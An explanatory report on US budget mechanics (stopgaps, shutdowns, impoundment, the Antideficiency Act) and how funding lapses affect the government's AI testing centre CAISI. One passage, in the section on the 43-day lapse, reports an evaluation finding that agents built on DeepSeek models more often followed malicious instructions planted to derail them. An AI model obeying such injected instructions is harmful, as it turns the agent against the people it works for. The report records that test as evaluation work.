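# Contingency planning for AI safety funding when legislatures delay or withhold budgets

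## How public money for AI safety work is interrupted

Several governments pay public bodies to test advanced AI systems, fund research on making them safe and respond when something goes wrong. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026) is mainly responsible for the testing. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the European Union has an AI Office. All three depend on money that a legislature must approve, and the legislature may approve it late, approve too little or reject it. The executive may also withhold money that the legislature has approved. Contingency planning means deciding in advance which work such a body will continue if this happens, how it will fund that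 work and what can wait.

A gap in funding harms testing, research and incident response in different ways. Testers need access to a model after its developer has nearly finished it and before its public release, which may give them only weeks. A company has little reason to delay a launch because a government office is closed, and tests done after the launch cannot change the release. Research moves more slowly, and the damage there is the loss of staff. A researcher whose renewal is delayed for three months may take another job, and restoring the money in the fourth month does not bring the team back together. In incident response, delays of hours matter, because somebody has to answer the phone, work out what a system did and warn others who are exposed.

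The Department of Commerce's *Plan for Orderly Shutdown Due to Lapse of Congressional Appropriations* (2023) predates CAISI but gives a rough idea of what a lapse in funding interrupts. Most research at NIST stops, as does support for organisations that hold the department's grants. The National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws, stays up. The department counted 52,507 employees and planned to keep at most 8,301 at work, roughly one in six.

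### One dollar, from vote to payment

Congress funds AI testing through an appropriation, a law that lets a public body commit a stated sum for stated purposes during a stated period. Most US agencies get their appropriations from 12 annual bills, for a fiscal year that begins on 1 October. After the President signs a bill, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, must apportion the money before the agency can use it. Apportioning means releasing the year's money in portions so that the agency does not run out by spring. The agency then obligates the money by making a binding commitment to pay it, and the Treasury pays only after that.

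When an agency commits, or obligates, money depends on what it is paying for. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains in a legal report on shutdowns that an agency awarding a grant obligates the full sum the award requires it to pay. Salaries become obligations only as employees earn them, pay period by pay period. So if an agency signs a university team's grant in September, the team's money is already obligated, while the agency's own testers never have more than a couple of weeks' pay obligated. This difference explains much of what stops and what continues in a shutdown.

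The dollar can stop at four points: a late budget, a lapse, a withholding or a cut.

A late budget seldom stops public money for AI safety work altogether. Congress usually bridges the delay with a continuing resolution (CR), a stopgap law that funds agencies for a limited time, normally at last year's rate. *Apportionments Under Continuing Resolutions* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), calculates the amount available by multiplying an account's annual rate by the share of the year that the CR covers. The current CR covers the 72 days to 11 December 2026, so it releases a little under 20 per cent of the annual rate. A hypothetical testing unit with $10 million a year would have $1.97 million, too little to sign a $3 million computing contract in October. OMB grants exceptions only in extraordinary circumstances, and wanting to sign full-year contracts early does not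 qualify.

Stopgaps also normally bar new programmes, meaning work that the agency had no authority to do in the previous year. An agency may still start work that it could lawfully have done that year but didn't. A testing unit with a broad mandate can therefore take up a new kind of test under a stopgap, but a unit that needs Congress to create the programme has to wait.

Congress can write exceptions, which budget officials call anomalies, into the stopgap. One type raises the annual rate. Another keeps the rate but lets the agency spend faster. In the budget office's example, an account that may draw 90 days' money during a 76-day stopgap gets $4.932 million instead of $4.164 million. Agencies have to request anomalies, sometimes at very short notice. When a stopgap expires before the end of January, the Office of Management and Budget collects requests for the next one about a month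 ahead and may want answers within 24 hours. A small unit that has not drafted its case by then will probably miss the deadline.

In a lapse, or shutdown, no appropriation is in force, and activities must stop unless they have another lawful source of money or a legal exception. Most staff who test AI systems are sent home. If a stopgap provides money while the budget is late, they can keep working, but with less than they hoped for.

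Withholding, which lawyers call impoundment, happens when the executive delays or refuses to spend money that Congress has already approved. Congress's auditors and the White House dispute the legal limits of this practice. The budget office can hold the money at apportionment, or the department can leave the grant unsigned. From the outside, this is hard to tell from ordinary slowness because, as the legal publisher Mondaq (2026) points out, enacting a budget does not guarantee immediate access to the money. If the money is available for only one year, delay alone can have the same effect on a research team as a cut, because nobody can commit the money after the year ends.

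A cut is the legislature's own decision to give less money or take back money it has given. The headline figure can leave out much of the cut. In another of the budget office's worked examples, an account with a $100 million appropriation loses $50 million to a recurring rescission (a cancellation of money already voted) and $30 million to a compulsory transfer, leaving $20 million to run on. A proposed cut can also reduce funding before it becomes law. If a committee in either chamber has reported a bill with nothing for an entire account, or either chamber has passed one, the automatic release for that account under the stopgap is zero. This rule applies only to whole accounts, so it does not affect a testing centre funded within a larger account, as CAISI is within NIST, even if a bill drops the centre.

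### How long the money lives

Every appropriation has a period of availability during which the agency may obligate the money, or legally commit it. This period may be one year, several years or unlimited ("no-year" money). When a fixed period ends, the appropriation enters an expired phase of five fiscal years. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency may still pay and correct old commitments during this phase but may not make new ones.

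How long money stays available decides most of what survives a lapse in funding. If Congress has passed neither a budget nor a stopgap by 1 October, a testing unit on one-year money cannot pay its staff. If the unit has a balance left from two-year money, that balance carries over, and budget lawyers call the work it funds exempt, meaning that the shutdown rules do not apply to it. A grant signed in September can still be paid, because the Treasury can use expired money, but the work may be disrupted. The Commerce Department's shutdown plan suspends help to grant holders. It also has contracting officers issue stop-work orders where a contractor needs daily supervision or access to government buildings and computers, unless the work supports something that may lawfully continue. A team that uses its own computers is therefore much less exposed to disruption than one that relies on a federal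 laboratory's.

Money provided by a stopgap is available for new commitments only while the stopgap runs, even in an account whose regular appropriations last for years. When a lapse follows a stopgap, as it would in December 2026, planners can therefore count only on the balance carried over from earlier years' appropriations laws.

An agency cannot cover a funding gap with just any leftover balance. It may spend money only for the purpose for which Congress appropriated it, and may move money between accounts only if a law permits it. Where Congress has appropriated a specific sum for something, the agency may not add to that sum from a more general fund. In October 2025, the Pentagon apparently paid soldiers from leftover research and development money. The White House argued in talking points that more general funds became available once the specific appropriation for military pay had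 lapsed. The Congressional Research Service calls that reasoning novel and found no clear endorsement of it by the Attorney General or the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office. An AI testing unit would be unwise to base a contingency plan on this reasoning.

### The ban on spending, and the duty to plan

The legal basis for US government shutdowns is the Antideficiency Act, a set of provisions of which the oldest dates from 1870. At that time, agencies often spent a year's money in a few months and then returned to Congress, which had to provide more or let the work stop. The Act forbids officials to spend or commit more than Congress has appropriated, or to commit the government to any payment "before an appropriation is made unless authorized by law". It also forbids agencies to accept voluntary services except in emergencies, so a manager may not accept a tester's offer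 to finish an evaluation unpaid. Officials who break these rules risk suspension or dismissal, and up to two years in prison if the breach is wilful.

For more than a century, federal agencies without a budget delayed hiring and travel but otherwise kept working, and Congress approved the spending afterwards. Nobody read the Antideficiency Act as requiring them to close. In 1980, the Comptroller General and then the Attorney General concluded that the Act requires agencies to suspend most operations when they have no budget. Modern shutdowns are based on those two opinions, and Congress could end shutdowns by amending the Act.

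Some work may continue after its funding lapses. Officials call this work "excepted", whereas "exempt" work still has funding. *Agency Operations in the Absence of Appropriations* (2025), section 124 of the Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-11, gives four grounds for excepting work: a statute or court order expressly allows it; other lawful work depends on it; the President needs it for his constitutional duties; or stopping it would imminently threaten human life or property.

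During a funding lapse, AI safety work would rely mostly on the exception for emergencies involving the safety of life or the protection of property. The Justice Department requires that an activity have a reasonable connection to the safety of life or property, and that delaying it pose a sufficiently imminent threat. Since 1990 the statute has also excluded ongoing, regular functions whose suspension would not create such a threat. A team handling a live attack on a government network has a good case for continuing, but the case for routinely testing a model that may prove dangerous is poor because nobody can show imminent harm before running the test. The Comptroller General interprets "property" as property that the government owns or is responsible for, so damage to a private company's systems may not count.

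During a funding lapse, an excepted response team in one department might need CAISI's testers to tell it what a model can do. The executive branch has claimed that one agency's work can be excepted because another agency's excepted work relies on it, but Congress's auditors rejected that same argument in a case about fishing rules. The legal basis for calling in the testers would therefore be disputed, and their managers would want a lawyer's note on file before the lapse, when there is time to get one.

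Circular A-11 requires every agency to file a plan for a lapse in funding with the budget office. Agencies update the plan at least every two years, by 1 August of odd-numbered years, and whenever a programme's funding source changes or its work grows or shrinks significantly. The plan covers a short lapse of one to five days and any changes needed if the lapse lasts longer. For each component, the agency lists how many staff it will keep, on what legal ground, and how work will restart. Agency heads and their general counsels make these decisions, so a testing unit that wants to influence them has to make its case inside its department well before the deadline.

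Agencies do not always meet the deadline for their shutdown plans. The R Street Institute's *Open Letter to the Director of OMB* (2025), sent the day before the 2025 shutdown, cited OMB's indication that some agencies had missed that year's August deadline. The same day, Vought (2025), the OMB director, instructed agencies in *Status of Agency Operations* to carry out their plans, regardless of what condition the plans were in.

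### Recent lapses, and the deadline of 11 December 2026

NerdWallet, a personal finance site, counts 22 US government shutdowns since 1976. Most lasted hours or days, but the recent ones have been longer.

| Lapse | Length | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 16 days | Government-wide |
| December 2018 to January 2019 | 35 days | Partial |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | 43 days | All 12 annual bills missing |
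| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | 4 days | Partial |
| 14 February to 30 April 2026 | 76 days | Department of Homeland Security |

The 2025 lapse lasted 43 days, counting the day the stopgap became law. Some sources give 42. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026*, for example, counts only the full days without an appropriation, up to 11 November. Some part of the federal government lacked an appropriation on 123 of the 212 days from 1 October 2025 through 30 April 2026, so a plan that treats lapses as rare underestimates the risk.

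The effect of a funding lapse depends as much on which appropriations have lapsed as on how long the lapse lasts. On 30 January 2026, money ran out for the Pentagon, Homeland Security, the health and education departments and others (Vought, 2026, *Status of Agency Operations*), but Congress had already passed the year's Commerce, Justice and Science bill, which funds NIST. The White House's own offices were split in the same way, according to a shutdown plan drawn up that day (Executive Office of the President, 2026). The Office of Science and Technology Policy, funded by the bill that had passed, kept all 25 of its staff, while the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose funding had lapsed, planned to furlough 14 of its 33.

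The current deadline comes from a stopgap funding law that passed by unusually wide margins. Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026) reports votes of 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, with both parties keen to avoid a shutdown before the November elections. The law also delays a proposed budget-office rule that would give political appointees more power over the approval of federal grants, which matters to any research team that relies on public money. The delay will be up for negotiation again in December.

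By 30 November, none of the 12 annual spending bills was law; the House had passed three and the Senate none, according to International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. A funding deal needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the two parties disagree over money for the war in Iran. Cyprus Mail's *Congress struggles to avert US shutdown as Iran war divides lawmakers* (2026) quotes Democrats who are torn between refusing to fund the war and refusing to close the government. A funding lapse would be the third of 2026 (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*) and the fourth since January 2025.

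Another stopgap looks more likely than a shutdown. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that the White House has sent Congress a list of anomalies, or exceptions to the stopgap's standard funding terms, for a measure that could run to 31 March. The list includes missile defence and a space programme. On 2 December negotiators were closing in on an extension into late March, according to The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*. Early on 3 December the betting site Polymarket put the chance of a shutdown by 12 December at 17.5 per cent, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). That chance is low but still high enough to plan for.

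If the talks fail, funding will lapse on Saturday 12 December. Unless Congress passes some of the annual spending bills first, the lapse will affect every agency that depends on annual appropriations, this time including NIST. If Congress instead extends the stopgap to 31 March on the usual formula, agencies will receive roughly another 30% of last year's funding, but half the fiscal year will have passed before they know their full-year budgets.

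### What a planner can use

Funding that stays available for longer helps most during a lapse, because work can continue while it has a valid balance to draw on. The 2023 Commerce plan listed 1,256 employees funded this way. Such funding protects less well against cuts, because rescissions often take balances left over from earlier years, and large unspent sums are easy to find. It offers no protection if the executive declines to release it.

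A reserve is money set aside in advance, with a rule for when it can be spent. A US agency cannot build one by saving part of a one-year appropriation, because it cannot commit that money to anything new after 30 September. Congress has to agree beforehand to provide the reserve as multi-year or no-year money.

A default rule continues spending at the old level if the legislature misses its budget deadline, so legislators do not have to decide on interim funding during a crisis. The European Union has such a rule. The Prevent Government Shutdowns Act, a bill before the current Congress, would create a similar one in the United States by continuing funding at the previous year's rate for two-week periods that renew automatically until a budget passes. This would remove most of the danger of a lapse for an established testing centre, but a programme that had no money last year would get none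 under the default. Legislators might also delay more if they had less to fear from delay.

A priority list takes time to prepare but no money. Every federal agency already has one in its lapse plan, but that plan sorts staff by what the law allows. A testing unit also needs its own list of which evaluation to finish before funding stops, which contract to sign while the stopgap is still in force, which data a partner outside government should hold, and which work to restart first. The official calendar leaves little time to prepare this list. The Office of Management and Budget reminds agencies of their plans a week before funding expires (4 December for the current deadline), and agencies notify staff about two business days before it expires.

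Outside funders, chiefly foundations and companies, can spend without waiting for Congress. They are most useful for work that already happens outside government, because furloughed federal staff may not use their offices, computers or network connections even if someone else offers to pay them. A foundation can keep an independent evaluator testing through a lapse but cannot easily reopen a government laboratory. The evaluator will also lack any classified information or confidential access that the government's testers had.

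## The US AI testing centre in the 2025 shutdown

The Department of Commerce posted its shutdown plan only two days before funding lapsed on 1 October 2025, according to Thorn Run Partners' *U.S. Federal Agency Shutdown Contingency Plans* (2025). NIST would keep 1,183 of its 3,426 employees (34.5 per cent), as Friedman reported in *Shutdown plans* (2025). The department as a whole expected to send home about 81 per cent of its staff, roughly 34,711 people, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chips, Export Control Programs Continue as Government Shutters* (2025). Semiconductor research probably explains part of the difference. NIST could keep paying for it with money from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, as Zhang noted in *Federal Science on Pause Amid Shutdown* (2025). Most research at the agency would stop, as in the 2023 plan, so an employee who stayed was not necessarily a researcher, let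 alone someone who tests AI models.

In *What the government shutdown means for tech*, Axios quoted the department as saying of CAISI that certain activities "funded through means other than annual appropriations may continue". In that sentence, the department did not name the activities or give a funding balance or staff number, and by using "may" it avoided committing to continue any of them.

The Census Bureau, another part of the same department, had a much more usable entry. According to extracts in The Census Project's *Commerce Department Shares Government Shutdown Plans for Census Bureau* (2025), the bureau would use carryover, money left from earlier years, to keep its 2026 Census Test on schedule. It committed to calculating its remaining spending authority before any lapse. It also listed the work this money would cover, including printing, opening regional centres and starting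 recruitment, and the work that would stop, including data collection for the American Community Survey. A manager there could therefore tell who should come to work on 1 October, while a manager at CAISI could not unless the centre had a more detailed list of its own.

### How an agency sorts its work

The Department of Commerce's 2023 plan listed five lawful grounds for continuing an activity during a funding lapse. Only two, money from another source and emergencies, matter for most of a testing centre's work.

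Managers first ask whether the activity has funding other than the current year's appropriation, whether that funding is still within its period of availability, and whether Congress provided it for this kind of work. If all three are true, staff keep working and getting paid. The answers can change during a lapse, though. In its own plan, the Department of Energy expected staff with other funding to work only until that ran out too. A balance covering three weeks of salaries would have kept CAISI's testers at work until 21 October, three weeks before the lapse ended.

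If there is no such money, managers ask whether stopping the work would endanger life or property. Commerce's 2023 standard required a reasonable likelihood that delay would compromise safety "in some significant degree". Work that meets the standard may continue, but the exception provides no funding, so staff work without pay until the lapse ends.

Any work that meets neither condition stops. Staff come in for up to four hours on their next working day to cancel meetings, secure files and give their supervisors a personal phone number, because they will soon lose access to their work phones.

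The remaining grounds, such as the President's constitutional duties, look remote from AI testing, but an agency has some freedom to choose which ground it cites. In an earlier plan, Commerce expected its investigations into whether imports threaten national security to continue on unexpired funds. In the 2025 plan, it justified the same investigations on national security grounds, a change Korte noted in *Trump to Keep Tariff Probes Running Through Government Shutdown* (2025). The department could have tried the same argument for CAISI's tests of foreign models, but in the sentence Axios quoted, it cited only funding.

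### The $10 million award

The best-documented candidate for CAISI's other money is an award from the Technology Modernization Fund, a central fund for US government IT projects. In July 2024 the fund awarded the Department of Commerce $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The General Services Administration's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) lists four purposes for the award: creating evaluation tools, testing AI models and safeguards, issuing guidance, and conducting technical research. The fund argued that federal agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them.

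The award was as large as the sum, up to $10 million, that Congress had given NIST that year to set up the institute, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* (2024). Representative Haley Stevens, who had unsuccessfully asked Congress for a further $10 million, called the award a "one-time grant" and said the work needed consistent appropriations.

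The award's duration is much less clear. The General Services Administration gave no end date when it announced the money. The fund pays in increments and supervises projects as they go, so NIST may never have held the full $10 million at once. Budget filings collected in OpenOMB's *Technology Modernization Fund* show that the fund transfers money to an agency under a written agreement for each project. The agreement with NIST would presumably settle the dates, but the announcement did not include it.

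There are two reasons to doubt that much of the award was usable in October 2025. First, the centre may have already spent it. At $10 million a year, the money would have run out in July 2025. Second, the money may have expired. When the fund made the award, it was running out of money from the American Rescue Plan Act, the pandemic relief law of 2021. Section 4011 of that law made the money available until 30 September 2025, the day before the lapse began. If CAISI's award came from this money and kept its terms, the centre could still have paid for a computing contract signed in September, but it could not have paid testers for October.

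The public record therefore does not establish that the award was the source Commerce meant. In 2023 the department expected NIST's laboratory programmes to continue where outside fees or agreements with other agencies paid for them, and CAISI may have had such an agreement. These agreements are less reliable in a government-wide lapse, because the paying agency may also have run out of available funds. Another possible source is carryover that NIST could lawfully spend on the centre.

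A one-off award protects a unit only if someone has checked when the award expires and held part of it in reserve.

### Three tasks

Suppose a developer gives CAISI an unreleased model in the last week of September and plans to launch it in late October. If the centre has valid funding on the terms of the 2024 award, it can test the model, because testing models was one of the award's stated purposes. Without such funding, the test almost certainly stops, because testing is regular work for the centre and nobody can yet point to an imminent harm.

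The case becomes arguable once the testers have found something. Suppose their half-finished tests suggest the model can break into well-defended networks, and the launch is ten days away. The managers can now point to a particular harm and a date. But a sceptical lawyer would reply that warning the developer, rather than finishing the tests, might avert the harm, and that this could take one employee an afternoon. The lawyer might treat the warning as excepted work and still stop the test.

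The centre has a better case for keeping staff to guard what it already holds. In 2023 NIST planned to keep staff on to monitor its research reactor and maintain laboratory equipment. An unreleased model on a government server needs protection for similar reasons, since a thief could copy it.

A workshop on standards for AI evaluation would stop, with little dispute, because it can take place in January instead. The 2024 award might have covered a workshop, since issuing guidance was among its purposes, but a manager with a limited balance would be unwise to spend it this way. Oddly, a CAISI employee who represents the United States at an international standards body may have a stronger case for working through the shutdown than a colleague testing a dangerous model. Commerce's 2023 plan classed NIST's representation at such bodies as necessary to the President's constitutional duties, presumably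 because he conducts foreign relations.

If attackers were using an AI system to break into a federal network, the responders might ask CAISI what the system can do and how to disrupt it. The 2024 award did not clearly cover emergency advice, so it might not pay for this work. The exception would fit well, however, because the harm would already be under way, the network belongs to the government, and Commerce expected in 2023 to keep NIST's cybersecurity operations going on the same ground. The department could also recall furloughed staff for the excepted work and send them home when it ended, though writing up the lessons would have to wait.

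The legal case for the work is less certain when the victim is private. The threat to patients should be enough to justify responding to an attack on a hospital, but the case is weak for a retailer, where nobody's life is at risk and the property is not the government's. It is also disputed whether one agency's excepted work can justify calling in another agency's staff. Responders who expect to need CAISI would do well to agree the legal basis with it in advance and to keep the testers' personal phone numbers somewhere accessible during a lapse.

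### The 43 days

On 30 September, the last day before the lapse, CAISI released an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted to derail them. The public could already download DeepSeek's models, so delaying this evaluation by six weeks would have done less harm than delaying a test of an unreleased model. NIST updated its page on the evaluation on 20 November, eight days after the lapse ended.

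There is very little information about the period between those dates. In October NIST said on its website that it had stopped updating most of the site and would not reply to submitted forms. It gave laboratory accreditation, semiconductors and the National Vulnerability Database as examples of programmes whose pages it would still update. CAISI was not among the examples, but the list was not exhaustive. In NIST's list of news from the centre, the item after the DeepSeek evaluation is a post on measurement science, but the entries are undated.

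There is no public sign of a test, a warning or a report by CAISI from the 43-day shutdown, but the centre may still have been working. Developers share unreleased models in confidence, so a test in October could have left no public trace. With most of the website frozen, CAISI may also have had nowhere to publish. A tester who stayed at home throughout would have lost 29 working days, longer than the few weeks that outside testers can expect to have with a model before its launch.

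CAISI's outside partners had more freedom to keep working. The centre had built some of its private benchmarks with academic institutions, and universities could generally continue using federal money already committed to them if they needed nothing from federal staff. According to Zhang, COGR, an association of research institutions, warned that researchers in federal laboratories or under cooperative agreements might be affected first.

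### Staff losses before and during the lapse

The centre was already short of staff when the lapse began. In February 2025 NIST was preparing to dismiss up to about 500 probationary employees, mostly recent hires, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025). In March the department dismissed 73, including 42 hired under special powers that the CHIPS and Science Act gave NIST to recruit experts in critical technologies, according to Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025). Axios reported that many CAISI employees had lost their jobs by October, but gave no figure. NIST as a whole had lost more than 700 jobs between the start of 2025 and early 2026, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026).

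These losses matter for contingency planning because a plan usually assumes that the unit can keep a few people working through a shutdown. In a unit that has lost many of its staff, only one person may know how to run a particular test, and a legal exception that allows the test to continue doesn't help if that person has left.

The lapse also brought a new threat of permanent layoffs. A week before it began, the White House budget office told agencies to consider them in programmes that met three conditions: their discretionary funding would lapse on 1 October, they had no other source of funding, and they were not consistent with the President's priorities. The instruction applied to staff whether or not their work was excepted (OMB, 2025). CAISI's other funding might keep some testers at work, and it would also take their programme outside the budget office's criteria for layoffs. The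 President's AI Action Plan gave the centre some protection too, because it assigned CAISI the evaluation of Chinese models.

Layoffs followed at Commerce, including at NIST. The budget office counted about 600 across the department, while a Commerce official put the number nearer 440 and could not explain the difference, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). A judge temporarily blocked the layoffs in mid-October. It is unclear whether any of those laid off worked for CAISI.

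### Starting again

Commerce expected furloughed employees back on their next scheduled workday after funding returned. Under its 2023 plan, they had to check the department's website or a telephone line to find out when that was. Each bureau then had to speed up payroll, decide which contracts to restart first, consider contractors' claims for the cost of the interruption, queue invoices and restore its normal financial controls. Contractors could not count on compensation. Zhang recalled that only some received back pay after the 2019 lapse.

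Before restarting a model test, the testers have to confirm that the developer will still give them access and that the model is the same version they had in September. If the developer has trained it further, the earlier results may no longer hold. If it has gone on sale, the test can only inform customers and other agencies. A tester who uses the four hours allowed for shutting down to record the exact version, the settings and the unfinished runs could save days of work later.

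The stopgap that ended the lapse funded most agencies only until 30 January 2026, 79 days after it became law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill* noted that agency leaders had to clear their backlogs while preparing for possible budget cuts. CAISI could resume testing in November but could not yet be sure it would be open to test a model that arrived in February.

### Should model testing be excepted?

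Commerce could have tried to avoid some of this by naming pre-release testing as excepted work in its plan. The main argument for doing so is that a 43-day lapse can cover the whole period in which a developer lets outsiders test a model. A strict reading of the law also stops the work that could produce the evidence of imminent harm the law requires.

The Department of Commerce already accepts a version of this argument for weather forecasting. It kept the National Weather Service running day and night through the 2025 lapse to protect lives and property, without requiring forecasters to show first that a storm was coming. The comparison is limited because dangerous weather is frequent and the harm from a missed warning is well understood. It is much harder to say how often a test at CAISI has prevented serious harm, or would have added anything to the tests that developers run themselves.

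The argument against naming CAISI is that Congress controls spending. The open letter to the director of OMB, dated the day before the lapse, acknowledged that a shutdown would be costly and disruptive, but argued that agencies must still obey the Antideficiency Act. Most agencies can describe their work as vital to somebody's safety. If that were enough to keep them running, Congress's refusal to provide money would have little effect, and the executive would decide which programmes survived. The tariff investigations illustrate how an administration with a choice of legal grounds will tend to find one for the programmes it favours. Whether CAISI benefited from such freedom might depend on who was President.

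The wording of the statute favours the narrow reading for routine testing, but that reading still allows a specific exception. Commerce could name in its plan a test already under way on a model due for release within weeks, where early results point to a serious capability for cyberattack or for making weapons. Most of the centre would still close, and the department's lawyers would have definite facts to check. They might still refuse because a warning to the developer is enough, but they would have to consider the question before the lapse.

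Congress could remove the doubt by passing a law that expressly allows such tests to continue during a lapse. This would also answer the objection about control over spending, since Congress would have made the choice. The Antideficiency Act has always left room for laws that expressly authorise work during a lapse, but in 2023 the Department of Commerce cited no such law for any of the employees it planned to keep at work.

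## The same centre on a flat budget and stopgap laws

CAISI has had enough money to stay open since the 2025 lapse ended. Its budget has stayed flat, at $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Part of the explanation is that Congress keeps missing its own deadline. None of the annual funding bills had become law when fiscal 2025 began. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025*, two stopgaps kept agencies running until 14 March 2025, and Congress then passed a continuing resolution for the rest of the year. The centre's $10 million for 2025 therefore probably owed more to a formula than to debate about how much AI testing the country needed. President Trump signed the fiscal 2026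 law funding the Department of Commerce on 23 January, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Fiscal 2027 also began on a stopgap.

Other sources put the centre's budget higher. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives the existing base as $11 million without explaining the extra million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million for 2026 by adding half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, apparently the award made in 2024. If it is a loan, it would have to be repaid from later budgets. NIST recorded a $4.3 million transfer from the General Services Administration for IT modernisation in fiscal 2025 and expected none in 2026. The transfer could be an instalment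 of the same money, but NIST booked it under general measurement work rather than AI, so it may belong to another project.

### What "up to $10 million" binds

Congress set the 2026 figure as a ceiling. In the wording quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, NIST is to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, including "up to $10,000,000" to expand the work through CAISI.

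"No less than" means NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI, while "up to" only caps CAISI's part of that at $10 million. NIST could give CAISI $10 million, $4 million or in principle nothing, and spend the rest of the $55 million on other AI work. A planner at the centre therefore can't count on the full $10 million.

Both phrases come from the joint explanatory statement, in which the appropriations committees set out how they expect agencies to divide the money. The law itself provides a sum for NIST's research account as a whole, $1,249.2 million in 2026. Unlike breaking a limit in the law, departing from an explanatory statement is usually not illegal, but the agency must ask the same committees for money the following year.

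Congress can make its instructions stricter than this. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill for fiscal 2027, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), reserves "not less than $16,400,000" for enforcing duties on dumped and subsidised Chinese goods. Because the minimum is in the bill, it would legally bind the agency. For economic development grants, the draft requires the agency to follow the amounts in a table in the explanatory statement, which would give the table legal force too. Either method would work for CAISI.

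The 2026 statement still gives the centre some protection. According to Federal Budget IQ, Congress directed agencies to follow the statement, submit spending plans within 45 days, and get the committees' approval before cutting any programme it lists. The plans would have been due on 9 March. Once NIST includes a figure for CAISI in its plan, a later cut would presumably need that approval. Until then, the centre's managers have to argue for their share within NIST and the department. The White House can also intervene at this stage. The budget timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented in June, shows the 2026 spending plan under review by the executive branch.

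### Seventy-two days' money

The current stopgap holds CAISI to its 2026 funding rate until 11 December. The Congressional Research Service notes that the usual limits on agencies during a stopgap leave Congress free to decide the full-year budget later. The administration has requested $16 million more for CAISI in 2027, along with 34 new posts. NIST cannot fill those posts in October on the assumption that Congress will approve the request.

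At $10 million a year, the centre's share for the 72 days is about $1.97 million. If Congress extends the stopgap to 31 March, it will cover 182 days and the total will reach $4.99 million. The table applies the same calculation to the larger budgets proposed for the centre.

| Annual budget | Origin of the figure | 72 days, to 11 December | 182 days, to 31 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 funding | $1.97 million | $4.99 million |
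| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | $3.95 million | $9.97 million |
| $27 million | Administration's 2027 request | $5.33 million | $13.46 million |
| $100 million | Withdrawn amendment to H.R. 9363 | $19.73 million | $49.86 million |

Only the first row describes CAISI's actual position, because the others assume Congress had already appropriated those sums. By the end of March, the centre would have received about $8.5 million less than if Congress had passed the administration's request on time.

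In NIST's costings for the 34 new posts, the average salary is about $146,000 and benefits add about 37 per cent, so each employee costs roughly $200,000 a year, or $39,000 for 72 days. A hypothetical centre with 30 such employees would spend $1.18 million of the $1.97 million on them by 11 December. It would have about $790,000 left for computing, contracts, travel and everything else, compared with about $4 million over a full year.

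A stopgap covers salaries reasonably well but works much less well for large contracts, which have to be funded at the start. About two-thirds of the increase NIST requested would go to costs other than pay and benefits, including research contracts, equipment and outside services. A stopgap therefore restricts the spending that would most help the centre test more models with its existing staff.

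The pro rata limit applies to NIST's whole research account, and CAISI's $10 million is less than 1 per cent of that, so NIST could in principle let the centre sign a large contract in October and ask another programme to wait. The centre could also sign a three-month contract and renew it, though it would have to repeat the paperwork and might pay more.

Carryover would help more. NIST's request asks Congress to make the research account's money available "until expended", or as no-year money, and the account already seems to work this way. NIST carried $81.0 million from fiscal 2025 into fiscal 2026 and recorded no expired balance. Its AI programme had $51.0 million in 2025 and committed only $38.2 million. The $12.8 million difference is larger than CAISI's annual budget, although the programme covers much more than CAISI. NIST would have held this money when the 2025 lapse began, so carryover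 could plausibly have funded the work that the Department of Commerce said might continue.

Counting on a similar balance in December 2026 would be risky. NIST planned to commit $70.0 million to AI during fiscal 2026 against an appropriation of $56.0 million, which would have used up what remained from earlier years. If it carried out that plan, the centre would have little or nothing in reserve for a lapse on 12 December. If hiring fell behind again, there may be more. Before the stopgap expires, CAISI's managers need to find out from NIST's budget office what the actual balance is and how much of it they may use.

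### An exception for the centre

Congress could relax the limit on CAISI with an anomaly, an exception written into a stopgap law, but there is no sign that anyone has formally asked for one. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) lists exceptions in the current stopgap for disaster relief, wildfires, food aid for women and young children, housing vouchers and the 2028 Olympics. In November the White House sent Congress its requests for the next stopgap. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) mentions $2 billion for NASA's Artemis moon programme, $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence project, more than $20 billion for submarines, and money for munitions, a battleship and military health. Defense Daily's *White House Seeks Exemptions In Next CR For Munitions Boosts, Trump Battleship* describes much the same defence items. Neither source mentions CAISI, but neither gives the full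 list of requests.

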